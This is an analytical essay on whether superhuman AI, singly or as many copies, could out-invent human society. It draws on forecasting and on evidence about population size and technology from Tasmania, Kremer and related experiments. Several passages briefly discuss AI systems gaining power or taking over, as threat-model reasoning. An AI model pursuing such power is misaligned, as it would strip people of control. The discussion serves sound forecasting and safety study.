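# Could a superhuman AI out-invent human society, and how much would its scale matter?

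## The question and its terms

A superhuman AI is an AI system more capable than the most capable human at some kind of cognitive work, such as proving theorems, writing software or designing drugs. It might be slightly better than the best living chemist, or as far ahead of that chemist as the chemist is of a schoolchild. Many forecasts about AI depend on how much new science and technology such systems would produce, and forecasters usually compare the system with one person, such as a top engineer, a Nobel laureate or Einstein. But laboratories, companies and whole industries also produce technology, and a system that outperforms every individual in them may or may not outperform all of them together.

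The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War, illustrates the difficulty. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found in the project's once-secret personnel records that 125,310 people were at work at the peak in June 1944. Workers left so often that the project made about 610,000 hires, and he estimates that roughly half a million people, about one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that the project still took a long time even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for the speed and range of his thinking. If a mind somewhat better than von Neumann's had joined instead, would the bomb have been ready a week sooner, or a year? What if ten thousand such minds had joined?

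Even the headcount depends on who is included. Most of those people built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which made the material for the bombs. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, and its related sites employed a couple of thousand people at most, so few that they barely show on Wellerstein's graph. An AI would have to match about two thousand people to equal the designers, but some sixty times as many to equal the whole workforce, much of whose work was construction.

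### Three claims about what AI could contribute

People discussing AI and invention often conflate three claims. In each, an *agent* is a single running copy of an AI system.

1. The genius claim: one superhuman agent contributes more to technology than any human genius.
2. The lone-agent claim: one superhuman agent contributes more than all of human society.
3. The group claim: a large group of agents contributes more than all of human society.

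The lone-agent claim implies the genius claim, since geniuses are part of society, but the genius claim can be true without the lone-agent claim. For example, an agent twice as productive as the best living mathematician would make the genius claim true in mathematics, yet add only a small fraction to what the world's mathematicians produce in a year. The group claim is separate from both. Agents no better than ordinary engineers could out-invent society if there were enough of them and their work added up. Even a group of agents each better than Einstein could fail to do so if they all kept having the same idea.

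The claims are easy to blend. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a coming "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks the reader to picture 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. This is a version of the group claim that also assumes the genius claim for every member. It doesn't separate the effect of the number of minds from the effect of each mind's ability, and a reader who remembers only the Nobel Prize winners may mistake it for a claim about single minds.

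It is also unclear what counts as one contributor. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He allowed that it might be an ensemble of networked computers, but he excluded companies and the scientific community. He wrote that they can do things no individual can but aren't intellects, since nobody can, for example, hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A thousand copies of one AI system working to a common plan don't fit clearly into either category, because they are an ensemble of networked computers but also resemble a firm.

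For questions about technology, agreeing on what counts as one entity matters more than whether that entity can converse. An *entity* here is whatever one chooses to count as a single contributor: one agent, a coordinated group of agents, or an entire AI project with its staff and computers. Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether "an AI" could out-invent society, because one means a single agent and the other means a data centre. A *society-scale entity* has a total working capacity comparable to that of a large society's researchers and engineers. A *society-level accomplishment* is a result that normally takes many thousands of people, or generations of them, such as the atomic bomb.

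### Three measures of contribution

"Contributes more" is also ambiguous. One way to measure an entity's contribution is as a share of total output, meaning the fraction of a year's new technology that came from it. This measure is natural for comparing an AI with society, but it requires some way of adding inventions together, and the available tallies (patents, papers, productivity growth) are all rough.

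Another way is to measure how much sooner a result arrives than it otherwise would. Francis Crick and James Watson get most of the credit for the structure of DNA. But a commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014), argues that they were racing other scientists and that anybody with the right tools would have found the structure within a few months. If the commenter is right, Crick and Watson's share of the discovery was nearly all of it, but they brought it forward by only a few months. A gain in time is harder to establish than a share because it requires estimating when the result would have arrived without them.

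One can also ask whether the entity ends up with technology that nobody else has. The United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, even though the bomb was a small part of all the technology that the world developed in the 1940s. Conversely, a company whose AI made half of the world's inventions would have no exclusive technology if it published or sold every one of them.

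Which measure to use depends on what someone hopes for or fears. Someone waiting for a cure cares how much sooner it comes. A defence ministry cares which inventions a rival has that it lacks, and may not care who produced the larger share of the world's patents.

### Models, agents and copies

An AI *model* is a very large file of numbers. Its developer sets the numbers through training, in which computers run the model on huge amounts of text and on practice tasks, and repeatedly make small changes to the numbers to improve its output. Training a leading model takes a large cluster of specialised chips weeks or months.

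The file does nothing until somebody runs it. An *agent* is the model at work on a particular task, with its own context (its instructions and whatever it has read, written and found so far) and its own tools, such as a web browser or a program for executing code. Two agents are *copies* when they run the same model. Copies start with the same knowledge and skills, and differ only in their instructions, their tools, what they later read and do, and some randomness in how the model picks its words. If one copy discovers something useful, the discovery stays in its context until it passes it on or the developer trains it into a later version of the model.

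Many agents can run from one trained model because the model only has to be trained once, and running an agent takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that training took. When training ends, the same cluster has room for a great many agents. One set of chips can also hold the model and process many agents' requests at the same time. Amodei expects the resources that train a powerful model to be enough to run millions of instances of it. Each new physicist, by contrast, needs a couple of decades of schooling to reach the research frontier.

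### Three ways to be more than human

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. To such a mind the outside world would seem very slow.

A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that work together. It does best on tasks that divide into parts its members can work on in parallel, and its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better. According to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, corporations are the closest existing thing to one. But Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any current human group, so a collective superintelligence would have to outperform today's society.

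A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, but it need not be faster than humans at the tasks they can do. The usual analogy is with other animals. Neither one chimpanzee with a thousand years to work nor a group of a thousand chimpanzees would work out algebra.

Bostrom argues that the three forms differ in what they can do directly, since each suits different tasks, but not in what they can do indirectly, because any one of them could eventually build the other two. For example, a large group of human-level agents might spend its time designing a better model.

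*Superintelligence 5* also compares speed with numbers. A collective needs a task that can be divided, generally loses more effort to communication, and can't finish any single piece as quickly as a comparably powerful fast mind. So it seems that a fast mind can do whatever the equivalent group can do, at least as well. As an exception, the guide notes that people in a group bring different knowledge and approaches, and may think more productively as a result. The guide's reply is that one fast system could also try different approaches, one after another. This assumes that a real AI system would vary its approach enough, which is a separate question from whether it could.

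### Effective research labour

These three kinds of advantage suggest a simple way to put a number on an entity's capacity for research:

**E = N × s × q**

*N* is the number of agents working at the same time. *s* is their speed, or how many times faster an agent finishes a task than a human researcher does. *q* is the quality of an hour's work at a given speed, relative to a human researcher's. Their product, *E*, is the entity's *effective research labour*, measured in human researchers. If the formula holds, an entity with an *E* of 2,000 does as much research in a year as 2,000 human researchers.

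Forecasters already reason in roughly this way. The *Timelines Forecast* from AI 2027, a project that tries to predict the course of AI development, defines a milestone called the superhuman coder. A company reaches it when 5% of its computing budget could run 30 agents for every human research engineer on its staff, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast. For a company with 100 such engineers, *N* is 3,000 and *s* is 30. If *q* is 1, *E* is 90,000, or 900 per engineer. The definition covers work such as implementing experiments but not deciding which experiments to run, so this is not equivalent to 90,000 researchers.

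The forecast also defines speed by how long a task takes. To count as 30 times as fast as a person, an agent has to finish the task in a thirtieth of the time, whether or not it "thinks" 30 times as fast. An agent that writes code 100 times as fast as a programmer but needs five attempts where the programmer needs one has an *s* of about 20.

The formula is a first approximation, and it can give very different entities the same value. An *E* of 1,000 could describe a thousand agents of ordinary human speed and ability, a single agent that works a thousand times as fast as a person, or a single agent that works at human speed but does work worth a thousand hours of anybody else's in each hour. The first two may well finish together if they have a thousand unrelated bugs to fix, but most of the thousand agents will have nothing to do if the task is a proof in which every step depends on the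 one before.

Using *N* as a multiplier assumes that every added copy contributes as much as the first. *Superintelligence 5* gives a counterexample. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one, unless they had some clever way of dividing the search. Ten copies of a single model may do worse than ten different people, because they are liable to look in the same places and miss the same things. Coordinating to avoid that takes up some of their working time.

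The assumption behind *s* is that faster thought brings the result forward in proportion. Speed allows more steps to be taken one after another before a deadline, which greater numbers can't do. Greenblatt and Lifland treat this serial time as a separate quantity in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which compares imaginary companies that differ in labour force, computing power and serial time. But research also involves waiting. Amodei's definition of powerful AI, in which the model works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, includes the caveat that the response time of the physical world may limit that speed. If half of a project's calendar time goes on waiting for experiments, and better thinking can't shorten the wait, then even infinitely fast thought can at most halve the total.

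The strangest of the three assumptions is the one behind *q*, that people can trade quality for quantity, so that one excellent researcher equals some definite number of average ones. This is reasonable for routine work: a programmer who writes as much sound code in a day as four average colleagues combined has a *q* of 4. For a hard conceptual problem, there may be no such number. If no group of average physicists, however large, would have found general relativity in a given decade, then Einstein's *q* for that problem was infinite, while his *q* for filing patent applications may have been about 1. *Superintelligence 5* concedes that it's not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by any particular factor, partly because a mind can be better in several ways. A single value of *q* is therefore always an average over some set of tasks, and it can change a great deal with the choice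 of tasks.

Finally, *E* measures research labour, while all three measures of contribution concern the technology it produces. Two entities with the same *E* can produce very different amounts of technology if one works in a young field and the other in a field where earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

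## The case that technology comes from societies and not from single minds

Grace thinks introductions to the dangers of AI are often wrong about where human power comes from. They say that humans dominate other animals because humans are smarter, so anything smarter than humans will dominate humans. Her reasons for disagreeing together make a case against the lone-agent claim.

### Alice, Bob and the atomic bomb

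She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in 21st-century America. Alice might need a whole day to fetch water, while Bob can buy drinks, furniture and electronics from other continents without getting up. Intelligence produced most of what Bob has, but nearly all of that intelligence belonged to Alice and everyone who lived between them.

The argument that Grace builds on this comparison goes roughly as follows:

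1. Humans are powerful mainly because they share their discoveries, store them up over generations and coordinate in large numbers. The intelligence of any one person explains little of it.
2. The same holds for machines. An AI exactly as smart as a person, with no access to what society has stored up, should do about as well as Alice.
3. An AI that does have access is in the position of a clever person today. It adds a little to the common stock of technology, and whatever it earns buys a share of that stock.
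4. One person's addition is almost nothing compared with the whole, and twice almost nothing is still almost nothing. So an AI twice as smart as any human can afford a larger share of the technology that everyone has, but it doesn't get technology that is twice as good.
5. The results of greater intelligence will therefore not look like society-level accomplishments unless the AI is a society-scale entity.

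Step 1 includes coordination because Bob's advantage over Alice goes beyond accumulated knowledge. The most coordination Alice sees may be an occasional meeting of several tribes. Bob has banks, instant messages and the internet, and far more people to deal with. One could count all this as another product of invention, but Bob didn't invent it himself.

In support of step 3, Grace says that geniuses today live much as other people do. She cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The estimate fits the idea that a clever person buys a somewhat larger share of the common technology, but it is poor evidence for step 4, because an inventor may receive only a small fraction of what an invention is worth to everybody else.

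Her main example for the last two steps is the Manhattan Project, which still could not be finished in an afternoon after von Neumann joined. She concludes that anyone who expects an entity somewhat smarter than one person to make even better weapons is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

Suppose each of the 125,310 people working at the peak contributed equally. If somebody twice as productive replaced one of them, a three-year project would finish about 13 minutes early. The same replacement among the roughly 2,000 people who designed the weapons would save about 13 hours.

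Workers don't all contribute equally, and Grace doesn't claim that they do. She finds it plausible that certain people kept the project from needing twice as many person-years, though she suspects they did more managing than science. If one person's presence halved the labour required, that person was worth as much as the rest of the workforce combined. Step 4 would then be true of nearly everyone on the project, but not of a few people. It matters a great deal whether a superhuman AI would be like most of the workers or like those few, and we can't determine that from the averages.

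She also limits the argument to AI systems "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". In terms of effective research labour (*E*), such a system is one agent with a few times a researcher's speed and quality, so its *E* is perhaps 2 or 10. The Manhattan Project's *E* was in the thousands, even counting only the designers.

If she is right, the genius claim is true but the lone-agent claim is false. Somewhat superhuman AI systems would each contribute more to technology than the best human geniuses, but less than society as a whole. Many different buyers would use the results, and the systems wouldn't end up with a large stock of technology that nobody else has. They would also gain power slowly, since they may lack legal rights, useful positions and some of the information that people pick up by living in a society. They might still take power in the long run, as they become more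 capable.

### What the argument leaves open

Grace concedes that an AI can get much of society's knowledge by reading the internet. People also pick up unwritten knowledge by copying habits and working alongside others, and they use objects that embody what somebody else knew. A factory owner, for example, benefits from the engineering that went into the factory without understanding it. But she expects AI systems to have access to these sources as well, if people give them the same opportunities that humans get. Her best guess is that AI will be better than humans at both taking in information and coordinating.

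This makes step 2 mostly irrelevant to current AI. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing starts with much of Bob's inheritance, and nobody proposes limiting it to Stone Age technology.

Grace's larger concession is that her argument does not rule out great progress if many AI systems, taken together, can do more than a large human population. How much thinking the AI systems do in total is an empirical question. She says that all the AI in the world probably can't take over if it amounts to slightly more than one von Neumann, but probably can if it amounts to a million modern civilisations.

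In 2010 the software engineer Ramez Naam argued that greater-than-human intelligences already exist in the form of groups of people who work together using software and huge stores of knowledge. Vinding quotes him at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Naam's example is the chipmaker Intel, where hundreds of people use computers to design each chip. Better chips make the computers faster, which helps with designing the next chips. This loop has changed the world, but it didn't lead to runaway improvement, and Naam points out that Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger. Vinding adds that even a company like Intel is a small part of the world economy and depends entirely on the rest of it.

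In another essay, Vinding imagines that everybody wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would be no faster, and power stations would produce no more energy. People might then improve the machines more quickly, but he thinks they would soon run into limits, because most engines and energy systems already reach 15 to 40 percent of the efficiency that physics allows.

The example covers more than Grace's argument does, because a world full of people with an IQ of 200 is a very large group of clever minds. If it worked, it would count against the group claim too. But it is most convincing about what those people could do on the first morning, and the interesting question is what they would have built after twenty years. Engine efficiency is also a favourable case for Vinding, because a machine that already reaches 40 percent of the physical maximum can improve by a factor of 2.5 at most.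 No comparable figure is available for medicines or software.

### Do larger populations have better technology?

Step 1 is a claim about history. Anthropologists and economists have tested a closely related hypothesis, that larger populations develop and keep more complex technology.

The most famous case is Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the rising sea covered the land bridge and cut them off until Europeans arrived in the 18th century. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) recounts that the Europeans found a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these plus hundreds of others, including boomerangs, nets and canoes of sewn bark.

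Some of the missing tools had once existed on the island. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago the bone tools had disappeared. The Tasmanians had apparently also lost the ability to make warm clothing, despite the cool climate.

Henrich explains the losses with a mathematical model of how people learn a craft. In each generation, *N* learners try to copy the most skilled person. Copying is imperfect, so a typical learner ends up worse than the master by some amount *α*. But learners differ, and *β* measures how widely their results spread. A few of them do better than the master, by luck or by experiment, and the next generation copies the best of these. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

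**Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)**

where ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*, and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the probability distribution he chose. The first term is what imperfect copying loses. The second is what the group gains by having many learners, because the best of a large group is usually better than the best of a small one. If the loss is greater than the gain, the craft decays.

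Each craft therefore needs a minimum number of learners, and crafts that are harder to copy need more. The formula gives a minimum of about 1,700 if *α* is eight times *β*, and about 230 if it is six times *β*. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had an effective number of 800 to 1,000 learners among its roughly 4,000 inhabitants, after leaving out children and allowing for men and women learning different crafts. In a population of that size, the harder craft would slowly disappear while the easier one kept improving. Henrich sees this pattern in the record, where the Tasmanians' stone tools got a little finer while more complicated equipment vanished.

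Other researchers have suggested that the Tasmanians had no use for the things they gave up. Henrich answers by pointing to Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which lies farther from the equator and has a similarly cold, wet and windy climate. The people there used bows, barbed fishing spears and seal-hide nets, and making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. Their population was at least twice that of the Tasmanians, and they had contact with larger groups to the north.

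The facts about Tasmania are disputed, however. Henrich reports a suggestion that the ancient fish bones, which archaeologists had taken as evidence that Tasmanians once fished, came from the stomachs of seals. He replies that his argument does not depend on the fishing. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* summarises a more damaging objection from a later review of the archaeology. According to the review, Tasmanian technology did not become simpler overall. The islanders lost some simple bone tools, but they made other, more complex things, including clothes and canoes. Even if Henrich's reading is right, Tasmania is only a single case.

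Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, applies a similar idea to the whole species. An invention costs the same to develop however many people use it. So if each person has a fixed chance of inventing something, a population twice as large should improve its technology twice as fast. He also assumes that for most of history better technology led to more food, which led to more people. Together, these assumptions imply that a population's growth rate should be proportional to its size.

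Population growth mostly sped up as the population rose. In the estimates Kremer uses, there were about 4 million people in 10,000 BC. The population grew by 0.037 percent a year from then until the year 1 and by 0.073 percent a year from the year 1 to 1600. By the 1960s it was growing by about 2 percent a year. Growth then levelled off, which he attributes to rising incomes. The fit is impressive for such a simple theory, but the ancient numbers are rough guesses, and the test infers technology from population size instead of measuring it directly.

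His other test does look at technology. When the ice melted at the end of the last ice age, the sea separated five regions that then had almost no contact until about 1500. Kremer ranks them by land area, as a stand-in for how many people they started with:

- the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), with 84 million square kilometres
- the Americas, with 38 million
- mainland Australia, with 7.7 million
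- Tasmania, with 68,000
- Flinders Island, near Tasmania, with 680, where everybody died out within about 4,000 years of being cut off.

In 1500 their technology followed the same order. If land area had nothing to do with it, the chance of this would be 1 in 24 for the four regions that still had people, and 1 in 120 for all five. These odds are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare the theory only with pure luck. A large landmass also has more kinds of plants, animals and climates, which could help inventors even if population size didn't. Tasmania is also in this sample, so Kremer's evidence overlaps with Henrich's. And the theory gets some population densities wrong. When Kremer sets it to match the Old World's density in 1500, it predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, where he estimates 0.36.

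One of Kremer's remarks supports Grace's argument more than the statistics do. Belgium didn't invent most of the technology that made it rich, but Kremer writes that it has the education and institutions to use technology from elsewhere. This is step 3 of Grace's argument applied to a country, and it is a reason not to expect a country's wealth to track its own population.

Henrich and Kremer agree that more people help, but they disagree about how much. In Kremer's simple model, technology improves ten times as fast with ten times as many people. In Henrich's formula, going from 1,000 learners to 10,000 raises the gain term from about 7.5*β* to 9.8*β*, an increase of less than a third. These results don't contradict each other, because Kremer models all of technology and Henrich models skill at a single craft. But the two formulas give very different estimates of what a million AI agents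 would add.

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* compares the tools of 40 small groups that produce their own food. Population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in how many kinds of food-getting tools a group had, and 39 percent of the variation in the number of parts in those tools. The risk of running out of food made no significant difference in this sample, though the main rival explanation is that people who face greater risk develop more elaborate equipment.

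*Expanding the causal menu* reports that, in several surveys of hunter-gatherers, risk predicted the complexity of toolkits better than population density did. The same paper cites a tally by the archaeologist Mark Collard and others in which more than two-thirds of all tests failed to support the population-size hypothesis. In *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology*, Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argue against explaining changes in ancient technology by changes in population. The hypothesis may hold for farmers but not for foragers, a possibility that *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* mentions in its summary of the debate, but then it would not be a general law of technology.

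Experiments allow more control, though the inventions are small. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that Muthukrishna and colleagues had people learn skills such as tying complex knots, and then had newcomers learn from them in turn. Groups in which each newcomer could watch five predecessors did markedly better than chains in which each could watch only one. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) found that, in a computer-based task, groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could make in the same time. The groups did best when they were large and only partly connected. Individual reasoning still played an important part in producing the innovations.

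An earlier experiment by Derex and colleagues also found an effect of group size. But *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that the experiment tested whether groups could maintain a technology they already had, simple or complex. It didn't test whether larger groups go on to create more complex technologies, and an argument about invention depends on that.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment with the opposite result. Successive generations of participants made paper planes, and each person could learn from one, two or four earlier participants. Those with more examples had access to better planes, but only the participants who learned from a single person improved the design over the generations. People working alone improved about as much. Participants with more examples may have had too many to hold in mind, and so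 copied less selectively. If human memory was the limit, AI systems with a different sort of memory might not have the same problem.

The critics' results only slightly weaken Grace's comparison between Alice and Bob. The disputed studies mostly compare small groups with somewhat larger ones, whereas Bob has thousands of generations of invention behind him and Alice has very few. The results give no reason to think a lone genius could make up that difference. But they do undermine the idea that more minds reliably produce more technology. That matters for step 5, because a society-scale entity might match society in numbers without producing anything like its inventions.

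A more basic limitation of the historical evidence is that it compares groups of different sizes whose members are about equally clever. Henrich explicitly assumes that cognitive ability is constant across the human species. The evidence can therefore show that group size matters when ability is about equal, but not how the effect of group size compares with that of a large difference in ability.

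His formula even suggests that the two can substitute for each other. In it, the most skilled of *N* people is better than the average by about *β* times ln *N*, so the best of 1,000 is about 6.9*β* above average and the best of a million is about 13.8*β* above. If a newcomer to the group of 1,000 is 6.9*β* better than its best member, they help that one craft as much as a thousandfold increase in population would, provided that the others can still learn from someone so far ahead of them. Similarly, larger populations do better in Kremer's model because they contain more people who are lucky or smart enough to invent something. In both models, societies matter partly because a larger group is more likely to include an exceptional person.

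### Where the argument stops working

Grace's argument holds up well for a single AI somewhat better than the best human, wherever progress comes from the combined work of many people, as in building a plant to separate uranium.

The argument fails when all the difficulty is in one step. Grace herself gives a counterexample in a footnote. Suppose several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Then society as a whole can't solve a 10 either, and the first AI to do so is slightly better than the best mathematician and, by that measure, ahead of all humanity.

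More generally, the objection is that the abilities of many people don't add up to those of a more capable mind, just as any number of average physicists might never have found general relativity. If so, step 4 is wrong to treat one person's contribution as a tiny fraction of society's and a better mind's as a few such fractions. When nobody in a society can take a necessary step, the society contributes nothing to that step, so a better mind's contribution can't be a fraction of it. Still, people often solve a problem in pieces when none of them could have solved the whole. Nobody knows how much of technology depends on single difficult steps, and differing intuitions about this probably explain much of the disagreement.

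Speed is another objection to comparing one AI with one person. An agent as clever as a human but a hundred times as fast does a hundred years of thinking in a year. That would be enough to overtake a field with fifty researchers, and Grace accepts that an AI could get far ahead where few people are working on a problem. But to match the Manhattan Project's workforce hour for hour, a single agent would have to work about 125,000 times as fast as a person, and it would still have no hands for the physical work.

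This argument covers only "somewhat" superhuman AI. One can accept every step of it and reply that developers will go on to build vastly superhuman AI, because people want things that humanity can't currently do, such as curing every disease, and because companies and countries are competing with each other. Step 4 depends on the multiplier being small. Twice one person's contribution is still almost nothing, but a hundred thousand times that contribution is comparable to the Manhattan Project. The argument can't rule out a single mind being worth that much. Whether one could be is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how much room for improvement the tasks allow.

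Grace's partial answer is that the humans in the comparison also get better tools. An AI artist built in 2022 would work much faster than a human artist of 2015, but hardly faster than a human of late 2022 who had the latest AI tools. So a vastly superhuman AI should be compared with a society that has every tool short of that AI. This narrows the gap if people can get tools nearly as good as the AI and the person using the tool doesn't become the slowest part of the process, but neither condition is guaranteed.

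The remaining reply is that AI systems will come in many copies, so if groups beat individuals, AI systems will have that advantage too, and human cooperation will only delay their win. This reply denies that the AI side of the comparison is a single mind. It applies step 5, which makes an exception for society-scale entities, more than it objects to Grace's argument. She even imagines a world in which "each" AI system contributes more than the best human geniuses. A few million such systems would be a society-scale entity by most people's standards, if their contributions added up.

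Grace's premises are less favourable to human society in this comparison than the view she criticises. If she is right that power comes mostly from sharing knowledge and coordinating, and right in her guess that AI will do both better than people, then a large group of AI agents would have the advantage in the main sources of power, even if no single agent were cleverer than a good engineer. But such a group might take a long time to appear. Grace describes one possible future in which AI at first does a minuscule fraction of the world's thinking and takes several decades to reach most of it.

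Henrich's formula suggests roughly how a population of AI copies would differ from a human one. Copies of a model all start with the same skills, so copying loses nothing and *α* is zero. Even a small population of copies would never forget how to make a bone tool. But exact copying also removes the differences between learners that drive improvement in his model. If every copy makes the same attempt at a problem, *β* is close to zero as well, and having a million copies instead of a thousand makes almost no difference.

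## How much greater individual ability can add

In Henrich's formula, one very skilled newcomer can do as much for a craft as a thousandfold increase in population. In research more broadly, whether greater ability can replace greater numbers of people depends on how their contributions to a problem combine. There are at least three simple possibilities, and the same AI can look negligible or overwhelming depending on which is right.

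### Three models of a research problem

In the *additive* model, a society's output is the sum of everyone's work. If ten thousand people check old patents for a useful idea, they get through about ten thousand times as many as one person would. An agent worth ten researchers therefore adds 0.001 percent to the output of a society with a million researchers. Grace's argument that twice almost nothing is still almost nothing relies on this model, and so does the formula for effective research labour.

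In the *best-of-N* model, only the best contribution counts. If a thousand engineers each design a bridge and the city builds the best one, the other 999 designs add nothing. A larger group helps only because its best member is likely to be better. An agent whose design beats all thousand makes them redundant, but the city gains little if the agent's design is only slightly better.

In the *threshold* model, a problem requires some minimum ability, and people below that minimum cannot solve it, however many of them try. Grace's mathematics problem of difficulty 10 is an example.

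It is difficult to tell a real threshold from very long odds. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success, whereas if the chance is zero, they will produce none. But a thousand failures can't distinguish the two cases, because they are compatible with any chance up to about three in a thousand per attempt. So the historical record can't show that no number of average physicists could have found general relativity.

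Most large projects contain all three kinds of problem. Building the plants at Oak Ridge was mostly additive, choosing among bomb designs was closer to best-of-N, and some of the physics may have had a threshold.

### How far selection can take a population

The best-of-N model is the easiest to quantify. Suppose ability at some task follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes people's heights. Its standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and is 15 points on most IQ tests. The middle column below gives the expected ability of the best person in a random group, in standard deviations above the average.

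| Size of group | Best member, if ability is normal | Best member's output, if output is lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.85 above average | about 47 times the median |
| 1 million | 4.86 above average | about 130 times the median |
| 1 billion | 6.09 above average | about 440 times the median |

Increasing a population from ten thousand people to a billion raises the best person's ability by only 2.2 standard deviations, or 34 IQ points. Raising the average is far more effective. If ten thousand people had an average IQ of 140 and the usual spread, the best of them would be about 6.5 standard deviations above today's average. That is above the best of a billion ordinary people.

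Because a normal curve has no upper end, a large enough population could match any given mind, but the required size grows very quickly. About one person in 780 billion would be at least 7 standard deviations above average, and one in 1.6 quadrillion would be at least 8 above. The second figure is more than ten thousand times the number of humans who have ever lived. So if the best-of-N model is right and ability is normally distributed, no real population could match a mind 8 standard deviations above average by selection alone. Such a mind might still count as only somewhat superhuman, since it would be only about two standard deviations better than the best of a billion people.

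But the normal curve is an assumption. IQ scores follow it because test designers scale them that way, so the scores don't measure how much more a person 6 standard deviations above the mean can accomplish than a person at 4. The right-hand column shows output if its logarithm is normally distributed instead, so that each standard deviation multiplies output by about 2.7. The best of a billion people then produces nine times as much as the best of ten thousand.

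With other curves, large populations have an even greater advantage. In Henrich's model, each thousandfold increase in population raises the best person's skill by the same amount. With a normal curve, the first thousandfold increase (from one person) adds 3.2 standard deviations, the next adds 1.6 and the third only 1.2. How much a larger population helps therefore depends on the shape of the curve at its far end, where there are almost no people to measure.

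### Ability and labour are different kinds of difficulty

A discovery or invention can be hard because few people are able to make it or because it takes a great deal of work. Claude Shannon's theory of information, published in 1948, was hard in the first sense. Very few people could have written it, but Shannon did so without a large staff. The rocket that took astronauts to the Moon was hard in the second sense, because it needed hundreds of thousands of people, most of them competent engineers and technicians rather than geniuses. The classification of finite simple groups was hard in both senses. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof of this theorem, which fills more than ten thousand pages.

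So the rarity of the ability a discovery required is poor evidence of how much labour it required, and vice versa. An agent far above Shannon's level might produce several theories as important as his in a year and still be unable to build a rocket, while a million agents at the level of a good engineer might design the rocket quickly but never come up with a theory like Shannon's.

### Chimpanzees, chess and an alien message

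People who expect a single AI to outdo society often have the gap between chimpanzees and humans in mind. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans have landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in performance comes from better algorithms rather than size. If a modestly larger and better-organised brain made that much difference, an AI with a better mind than ours might gain a comparable advantage over us.

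He raises Grace's objection himself, nine years before her essay. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can talk and write. The more of the Moon landing we attribute to population size and language, the less we can attribute to the individual brain. And if a species gains the ability to accumulate knowledge only once, an AI can't gain it again.

Yudkowsky replies that communication and individual intelligence depend on each other. He argues that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably not understand linear algebra even in a million years. He also doubts that humans have exhausted the gains from communication, because people can't copy a skill into another person's head or make a thousand Einsteins, while AI systems might do both. He concedes that going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little may bring much larger gains than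 going from a little to a lot. But he points out that many people try and fail to learn linear algebra, which would be odd if our species had already reached the limit of abstract thought.

The chimpanzee example is good evidence for thresholds in ability, because adding more chimpanzees doesn't seem to help. But it doesn't show that another threshold of similar importance lies just above humans. The point about copying skills supports the group claim, since a lone agent has nobody to copy its skills to. The lone-agent claim therefore rests mainly on the argument that humans are unlikely to be at the limit, which doesn't show how large the remaining gain could be.

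Yudkowsky also gives an example of one strong mind competing with many weaker ones. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a team that anybody could join. More than fifty thousand people took part at least once, and about five thousand voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a fifth master advised it. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

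None of the three models fits this result very well. If the team members' abilities had added up, the team should have beaten Kasparov easily. If only its best member had counted, it should have played about as well as that member, but Yudkowsky says it played far better. So cooperation helped, though not enough to beat a much stronger player. This was also a single game, and in a footnote added later, Yudkowsky says that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum while the team couldn't see his thoughts, and admits that this weakens the evidence substantially. Chess also favours the lone player in a way that most engineering doesn't, because a team of five thousand still makes only one move at a time.

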